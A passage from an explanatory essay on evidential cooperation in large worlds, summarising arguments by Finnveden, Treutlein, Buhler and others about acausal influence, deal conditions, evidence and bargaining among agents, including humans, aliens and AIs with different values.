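Checking Carol's influence on Alice saves the same fifty cents without this drawback. Bob's analogous policy is to pay Alice only if she can influence him. Whenever her choice does influence his, he will find that out and pay, so she loses only payments that her choice could never have brought about. Finnveden doesn't consider the policy of pressing both buttons, but it shows that information about Alice's own influence still harms her when she also has the useful information about Carol's influence.

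These gains compare each policy with doing nothing and don't show how much money the players would end up with. Each would finish $2 ahead if all three paid unconditionally, but would average only $0.90 if all three paid only those who could influence them. Alice still prefers to be selective because, when she has no influence on Bob, her generosity doesn't make him more likely to be generous.

Finnveden speculates that the lesson extends to larger cases. If so, you should investigate whether other people would think they could influence you if they knew more, and help them to the extent that they would. Whom you can influence would matter only when it is related to who can influence you. He calls this conclusion "quite wild" and remains puzzled by it. The conclusion also depends on the no-prediction assumption. In Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has already acted on a forecast of your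 choice, you probably should care how good the predictor is.

Finnveden finds some reassurance in ordinary two-sided cases. Suppose Alice and Bob are playing the $1-for-$3 game, and a test would show whether their influence on each other is 0.5 or 0.1. Paying has an expected value of $0.50 in the first case and -$0.70 in the second. If they think 0.5 is 80% likely, paying without the test is worth $0.26. Paying only after a favourable result is worth $0.40 minus the cost of the test, so they should buy the test if it costs less than $0.14. This matches common sense, because Alice learns about both her influence on Bob and his on her from the same result.

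If Alice gives the higher figure only a 10% chance and Bob gives it 50%, a test costing less than $0.05 still benefits both. They could also bet on the result. If Alice pays when the test shows 0.5 and Bob pays when it shows 0.1, Alice's expected gain before the cost of the test rises from $0.05 to $0.17, because she thinks Bob will probably be the one to pay. Bob's stays at $0.25. Finnveden suspects that such bets require different priors, since people with a common prior aren't supposed to persist in a disagreement they both know about.

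In practice, such a test might reveal whether Bob reasons like Alice. If Alice already knows how Bob reasons but is unsure what that implies for the correlation between them, the test might instead represent further thought. Finnveden warns that this kind of uncertainty is hard to handle with ordinary probability theory. His 2023 follow-up, *Asymmetric ECL with Evidence*, extends his deal formula to agents who can gather evidence about their correlations.

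### Evidence that destroys influence

Alice has to leave out her own decision when she estimates Carol's influence on her. Suppose she has decided to pay and includes that fact. The probability that she pays is then 1 whether or not Carol pays, so she calculates Carol's influence as 1 − 1 = 0. If she has decided to refuse, she gets 0 − 0 = 0. Either way, Carol appears to have no influence on her, and if everyone reasoned like this, nobody would have a reason to pay.

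Evidence that doesn't depend on Alice's choice is different. Suppose a test e can come out true or false, and Carol's choice has no bearing on which. Then

c_CA = P(e true) × c_CA given e true + P(e false) × c_CA given e false

The influence Carol starts with is the average of what Alice might estimate after the test. With button c, for example, 0.5 = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0. The test can lead Alice to help Carol more in some cases and less in others, but it doesn't predictably lead her to neglect Carol. The equation holds because of the no-prediction assumption. Without it, P(e true) could depend on what Carol did, and the two terms couldn't be combined this way. Finnveden guesses that, under this assumption, Alice can safely use any information except her own choice and its effects.

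An EDT agent that could design its successor would face the same problem, because the successor will know what its parent chose. The successor may also be correlated with different agents than its parent is. Finnveden considers a case where Alice and Bob each build an agent to play for them, and each agent can pay $1 to send the other $10. Alice can build an agent that always refuses, or one that follows an updateless version of EDT, which judges its options by her original beliefs. If Bob builds an updateless agent too, the two will almost certainly act alike. Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that he will, but that her choice of agent is no evidence about his.

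An updateless agent would pay, because it would expect to gain 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4 compared with refusing. But Alice is deciding which agent to build. Building an updateless agent would cost her a dollar and wouldn't make Bob any more likely to build one that pays, so she builds an agent that refuses. If Bob thinks the same way, both get nothing, although each would have gained $9 if both had built updateless agents.

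Finnveden concludes that an EDT agent (the parent) would want its successor to help those the parent was correlated with when it made the decision, rather than those the successor happens to be correlated with. When influence runs only one way, this means helping those who could influence the parent. The successor should keep looking for evidence about who they were, while ignoring what the parent chose. Finnveden doesn't know exactly what algorithm would do this.

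An EDT agent that can't bind its future self has less use for evidence about who influences it. Suppose Alice can learn today whether Carol has influence on her. The information is useful only if it will also give tomorrow's Alice a reason to help Carol. Tomorrow's Alice won't act on it if it concerns only Carol's influence on today's Alice, and today's Alice has no reason to want it if it concerns only Carol's influence on tomorrow's Alice.

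An agent may prefer not to learn some things before she commits to a deal. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a 50% chance of becoming powerful, and both would benefit from agreeing that whoever becomes powerful will help the other. If Alice learns that she will be the powerful one before she commits, she loses her reason to take part.

### The market comparison

Finnveden's comparison with a market also makes the rule about evidence less surprising. People enter a room with goods but no money, and they can borrow without interest as long as they repay their debts before they leave. They have to sell something to keep buying, so money has to circulate, as help does among agents with one-way influence. What someone will pay for Alice's goods depends on how much they want them compared with other goods, and on how much their own goods are worth to everyone else.

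When people aren't sure how useful the goods would be to them, finding out helps the goods reach those who value them most, which benefits the group as a whole. But it also makes some people's goods more valuable and others' less, which only shifts bargaining power from some people to others. People who dislike risk would be better off without this shift, and Finnveden tentatively suggests that they might do best to fix everyone's bargaining power before investigating.

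In this comparison, Carol's influence on Alice corresponds to how much Carol wants Alice's goods. Alice needs to know this to decide whom to help. She doesn't need to know whose goods she herself wants most, as long as the people who might help her can find that out.

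## Whether unlike agents are correlated enough to cooperate

Finnveden assumes the figures for acausal influence in the examples, such as Alice's belief that she makes Bob 50 or 10 percentage points more likely to follow the procedure. Supporters and sceptics of ECL disagree mainly about whether agents with different values have that much influence on each other.

In a large universe, the comparison between influences matters more than their absolute size. The condition for a deal between paperclip makers and staple makers can take this form:

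(c_AB/c_AA) × (c_BA/c_BB) × (g_A·g_B)/(l_A·l_B) > 1

Each of the first two terms is one group's influence on the other group divided by its influence on its own members. The lower these ratios are, the more leverage a deal needs:

| Influence ratio on each side | Leverage product must exceed | If both sides have equal leverage, each must give more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 unit per unit lost |
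| 0.5 | 4 | 2 units |
| 1/3 | 9 | 3 units |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 units |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 units |

The paperclip deal has a leverage product of 6, so it works only if the ratios are above about 0.41 on each side.

Finnveden is fairly convinced that the two ratios multiply to less than 1 in all reasonable situations, since agents should have more influence on those who resemble them. He hasn't worked out which conditions on the agents' beliefs would guarantee this. If both groups are large and everyone uses the same probabilities, a standard result about correlations guarantees that the product is at most 1. The product is then the square of the correlation coefficient between the share of paperclip makers who cooperate and the share of staple makers who cooperate. So the dispute is about whether those two shares would rise and fall together, and thus how much Alice would raise her estimate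 for the staple makers if she learned that unusually many paperclip makers were cooperating.

### An argument that mentions nobody's values

Finnveden gives the example of people on Earth who care about the very long-term future. Some mainly want to bring about good things, and others mainly want to prevent suffering. If someone in the first camp helps the second, that is evidence that distant people with her values do the same, which sets her own cause back somewhat. It is also evidence that distant people in the second camp help the first. If the evidence is equally strong in both cases, she should be about as inclined to help the second camp's values as her own.

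The case for equal strength is that the argument for cooperating is almost the same in both camps. Its conclusion is that each should help the other, and it doesn't depend on what either wants. People in both camps have also thought about ECL in similar ways, so the similarity isn't purely hypothetical.

Finnveden's own counterargument is that we learn how people respond to arguments like this mostly by seeing what they decide. Someone's decision may therefore be stronger evidence about people who are especially like her than about others, and sharing her values may be an important part of being like her. He thinks his decisions give him somewhat less evidence about people with different values, "but not a huge amount less". Averaging over his uncertainty, he guesses that this evidence is at least 10% as strong as his evidence about people who share his values. If the figure were 10% on both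 sides, a deal would need a leverage product above 100.

Nguyen and Aldred (2024), in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, rely on a more abstract choice: whether to commit to benefiting the combined values of everyone who cooperates in this way. They are optimistic that many different agents would think of making this commitment. They also think that it is possible to make, and that agents are in reasonably similar situations when they decide whether to do so. If so, it doesn't matter that the agents' concrete options are very different. Nguyen and Aldred report that Caspar Oesterheld thinks acting on ECL is worth about as much to his values as multiplying by 1.5 to 5 both his own resources and those of the agents who share his values and whom he strongly influences.

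A commenter on their post agrees that a lot depends on this commitment but doubts that people can make it, because intending to help other values doesn't make your future self do it. Your future self will face a particular opportunity to help someone else by giving something up. Taking it may be evidence only about agents facing similar opportunities, not about everyone who once considered the abstract commitment. You could nudge yourself toward helping by spending time among people with different values. But the more specific the nudge, the fewer agents face the same choice, and the commenter is wary of changing his values irreversibly because of an argument he might later reject.

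Another commenter points out that adopting ECL can itself weaken the correlation between agents. Suppose you and someone else are alike except that you reason about ECL and they don't. Your decision to cooperate comes from a line of thought they never have, so it may be little evidence of what they will do. The outcomes of both agents' deliberation have to be correlated, including whatever each concludes about the correlation.

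### Why like-minded agents might be the only ones

DiGiovanni doubts that ECL should guide the actions of humans or early AIs, and thinks it probably shouldn't guide those of advanced superintelligences either. In the model of decision-making he sketches, an agent's choice is plausibly far stronger evidence about the choices of like-minded agents than about those of agents with other values. In a note linking to his post, he wrote that his scepticism "basically holds up", though he considers other topics more important.

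Jim Buhler makes a similar case in a 2023 essay, though he now thinks DiGiovanni makes it better and warns that the essay may not reflect his current views. According to Buhler, two agents' decisions are linked only if they have compatible decision theories, form beliefs in similar enough ways and have seen compatible evidence. He thinks earlier work on ECL often treats compatible decision theories as enough. Humans also update their beliefs erratically. Alice's reaction to an argument may depend on her mood or on who tells her about it, so two versions of Alice who hear it on different days might not be linked.

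Buhler compares this to evolution. Animals that look and behave alike usually do so because they share an ancestor. Unrelated species sometimes evolve the same features, but much less often. He thinks agents with completely different origins would be even less likely to meet all the conditions for linked decisions. The agents who do meet them probably have similar origins to Alice's, and so roughly her values.

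Fragile links alone don't rule out a deal. If Alice's mood can break her link with the staple makers, it can also break her link with other paperclip makers, and weakening every influence equally leaves the large-world condition unchanged. Buhler's argument requires links between agents with different values to break more often than links between agents with the same values. The comparison with evolution is a reason to expect this, but he doesn't estimate how large the difference is.

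He allows that the gains might still be fairly large even if only a tiny fraction of linked agents have other values, as long as the total number is enormous or infinite. Finnveden's formula gives this little support, because group sizes cancel out of it.

Buhler also objects that even if Alice is linked to some agents with different values, she has to know what they want. Nguyen and Aldred hope that the agents one can cooperate with have values roughly representative of a larger set that is easier to study, such as all civilisations that arose through evolution. Buhler replies that agents with other values could become linked to Alice in only a few specific ways, and that it would be surprising if the agents linked in those ways were representative. Simulating distant agents accurately enough to find out would probably use more resources than Alice would gain from the trade. He thinks that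 if she guesses, she is more likely to be a "sucker" than to gain anything.

Ignorance of this kind lowers leverage. Suppose Alice could give linked agents ten units for each unit she gives up, but has only a one-in-ten chance of choosing something they value. Her expected leverage falls from 10 to 1. Nguyen and Aldred recommend that humans leave the details to the future and look for actions that would benefit a broad range of agents without setting back humans' own values much. In response to similar suggestions, Buhler says he doesn't expect any obvious opportunities.

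### Aliens and misaligned AIs

Finnveden thinks the case for cooperation is strongest for values held by other humans. We know that minds very like ours can come to hold those values, and we can help by supporting the people who hold them or listening to their advice. With aliens, we have to rely on basic guesses, such as that they would prefer more space to less.

For evolved aliens, Finnveden guesses that we have about a third as much influence on civilisations that don't share our values as on those that do. He says he feels "pretty clueless" about this. He uses the figure to estimate how much more we should value benefits to a random distant civilisation once we take ECL into account. Let f be how much we care about such a benefit without ECL, compared with an equal benefit to our own values, and let r be the influence ratio. If other civilisations face a similar choice, ECL raises the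 figure from f to

f + (1 − f) × r

Finnveden estimates f at about 18%. He gives a one-third chance that he will end up with fairly simple values, which a third of evolved civilisations might share. Otherwise he expects to have complex values and to value benefits to distant civilisations 10% as much as benefits to his own. If r is one third, the 18% rises to about 45%, roughly 2.5 times as much. If r is 0.1, it rises to only 26%, and if r is zero, it doesn't change. He calls his numbers "terrible" and suspects that more thought would lead him to a multiplier between 1.5 and 10.

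For other people's views on this influence ratio, Finnveden links to a post about Johannes Treutlein's wager, which is to act as if you are correlated with agents who aren't exact copies of you. A commenter objects that agents can differ from you in many ways and still share your values. The wager may therefore recommend what you would have done anyway.

Finnveden expects us to have less influence on misaligned AIs (AIs whose values are very different from what their creators intended) than on evolved aliens. The AIs' minds probably differ more from ours, and they are likely to face decisions less like ours. He would be surprised if ECL implied that we should give random AI values more than half the weight of our own. But he thinks he might decide on reflection that cooperating with misaligned AIs is as reasonable as cooperating with aliens.

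Besides similarity of minds, the share of each group that follows EDT also matters. Finnveden imagines that almost nobody follows EDT before artificial general intelligence arrives, but that many AIs do. A human who follows EDT might then have more influence on the average AI than on the average human. An example with invented figures shows why this doesn't make deals much easier. Suppose 10% of humans and 80% of AIs follow EDT, any two agents who follow it have an influence of 0.2 on each other, and no other pairs influence each other.

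| | Influence on the average human | Influence on the average AI | Influence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human who follows EDT | 0.02 | 0.16 | 8 |
| An AI that follows EDT | 0.02 | 0.16 | 1/8 |

The human's ratio is 8 because there are so many suitable AIs. The AI's ratio is one eighth for the same reason, so their product is 1. If a human and an AI who both follow EDT had an influence of 0.1 on each other instead of 0.2, both ratios would halve. Their product would fall to one quarter, and the deal would need a leverage product above 4.

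Nguyen and Aldred suggest that a distant superintelligence may already know everything about us, in which case our actions are fixed from its point of view and it cannot influence them. They think updatelessness might help, since an updateless agent acts on its original beliefs. They also consider it possible that decision-makers fall into several clusters and have influence only within their own.

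### Whether anyone can be right about a correlation

These estimates vary widely, and it isn't clear what evidence could settle them. Suppose two researchers who care about human happiness are deciding whether to spend a few resources on paperclips. They hope this would be evidence that a distant AI, which wants paperclips, spends a few of its own resources on human happiness. One researcher thinks the AI is 90% likely to do so if they make paperclips and 30% likely if they don't, and so estimates their influence on the AI at 0.6. The other researcher estimates that influence at close to zero.

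The researchers will either make the paperclips or not. Even if they could later see what the AI did, they would learn nothing about what it would have done had they chosen differently. Since the AI's choice is the result of a fixed computation, there may be no fact about what it would have done. On this view, estimates of correlation are a by-product of the rules of thumb people use to predict reasoning they can't carry out in full.

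People also use these rules on questions whose answers they can check, so one proposal is to compare the rules instead of the final numbers. The researchers would try both sets on many questions they have no stake in, and trust whichever set predicted better. A more thorough method, which would take much more work, is to combine all the rules from the start and judge them by how well they predict everything either researcher has seen. Both methods assume that rules that work on questions with known answers will also work on the distant AI. The researchers might also think so hard that they work out what the AI does, and so lose any influence on it.

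Buhler instead assumes that there is an objective fact about whether two agents' decisions are linked. He acknowledges that this is controversial but thinks his conclusions would be the same either way.

If the two sides of a deal still disagree, each judges it by its own estimates. Some disagreements don't matter. If the paperclip makers think every correlation is twice as strong as the staple makers do, c_AB and c_AA both double and their ratio stays the same. Finnveden expects something like this if the two groups disagree about decision theory in general.

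A disagreement about relative influence is more serious. In the paperclip example, both ratios are 0.5 and the result is 1.5. If the staple makers lower their ratio to 0.2, the result falls to 0.6 and the deal fails. If the paperclip makers then raise theirs to 0.9, the result rises to 1.08 and the deal is just possible again, but they receive only about 1.1 to 1.2 paperclips for each one they give up, instead of between two and three. Disagreement within a group also causes problems, because members who think the link is weak may refuse to take part, which leaves the other side less to gain.

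### Settling on the same deal

Even strongly correlated agents have to reach compatible deals without communicating. In his 2023 paper, Treutlein models this as a bargaining problem with incomplete information. Each agent knows its own values and situation but can only assign probabilities to everyone else's, so a solution must specify what each possible kind of agent would do. In his toy examples, the gains from trade shrink as an agent becomes less confident that the other exists.

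Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium, in which each player takes into account what their action indicates about the others. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, no player can do better by changing their action while everyone else's stays the same. Suppose that in the $1-for-$3 game there is a 99% chance that both players pay and a 1% chance that both refuse. Alice expects $2 if she pays and nothing if she refuses. Paying remains better as the 1% shrinks towards zero, so both paying is a dependency equilibrium.

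Both players refusing is also one, because if their choices are unrelated, paying just loses a dollar. The concept therefore identifies outcomes that some pattern of correlation could support. It doesn't show that real agents have the required correlation or which outcome they should choose.

Treutlein shows that to reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, all cooperators must maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions. The bargaining problem is then to choose the weights. He argues against choosing them simply by putting everyone's utilities on a common scale, and suggests that agents might converge on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains relative to no deal.

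Two sensible rules can still give different answers. In the game where Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5 and each has an influence of 0.5, Finnveden's suggestion of equal expected gains has Bob send $2.33. Maximising the product of the expected gains has him send $2.25, which gives Alice an expected gain of about $0.13 and Bob $0.25. Alice pays $1 and expects to gain under both rules, so it does little harm if she expects one and Bob follows the other. If the range of acceptable deals were narrower, or both sides had to choose an amount, the mismatch could leave one of them worse off.

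The agents may not agree on what counts as not cooperating. In Nguyen and Aldred's example, another agent can pay $1 to give us $10, keep the dollar, or keep it and give us $1 at no cost. We might assume that without a deal it would give us the free dollar, while it assumes it would give us nothing. We would then think we gain $9 from its cooperation, while it would think we gain $10. If the influence is 0.5, it might think we would send up to $5 in return, when our limit is $4.50. Nguyen and Aldred mention a view in unpublished work that differences in agents' options are severe enough to make ECL irrelevant. They think these problems only reduce ECL's expected value.

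### When two players do better without the third

The procedure in *Asymmetric ECL* compares its joint policy with everyone naively pursuing their own values. Finnveden constructs a game in which this is the wrong comparison. There are three players, i, j and k, and each has a button:

- i's button takes $1 each from i and k and gives $3 to j.
- j's button takes $1 each from j and k and gives $3 to i.
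- k's button takes $1 from k and gives $1 each to i and j.

They can also transfer money to one another dollar for dollar.

| Who presses | i | j | k | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| i and j | $2 | $2 | −$2 | $2 |
| All three | $3 | $3 | −$3 | $3 |

Following the procedure exactly would produce a deal that leaves everyone above zero, such as $1 each. But i and j can get $2 each without k. A three-way deal would need at least $4 to match that without leaving k with a loss, and the three can produce at most $3. So in every three-way deal, either i or j would rather have excluded k, or k would rather that nobody had cooperated.

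Treutlein discusses this kind of problem as coalitional stability, which requires that no group can do better by leaving the wider deal and cooperating among themselves. Finnveden thinks i and j would probably exclude k. Player i can reason that if she cooperates with j at k's expense, j will probably do the same, which is all she wants. The outcome might differ if the game were part of a larger setting where treating people fairly mattered.

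The three might still produce the full $3. If k believes that i and j will cooperate whatever he does, he starts from a loss of $2. He could press his button, hoping this is evidence that they will compensate him. If i and j each send him $0.75, they each end up with $2.25 and he ends up with −$1.50, so all three do better than if he had refused. Finnveden doesn't know whether k could reasonably believe this, or how to build the reasoning into a general procedure. A procedure that assumes nobody else will cooperate if k doesn't would give him a reason to refuse, since he wants nobody to cooperate.

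Finnveden also wonders whether the procedure still works when everyone is guessing wildly at everyone else's beliefs. Humans can follow it only crudely, while some of their possible partners may be far more capable. It isn't clear that a human's sincere but crude attempt is evidence that such an agent uses its own much more advanced version, or that the agent's use of that version is evidence about humans. A more sophisticated agent might also change the procedure substantially on reflection, in which case a human following the original version could be doing something quite unlike what the agent does. He leaves open whether humbler versions of ECL would still work in that case.
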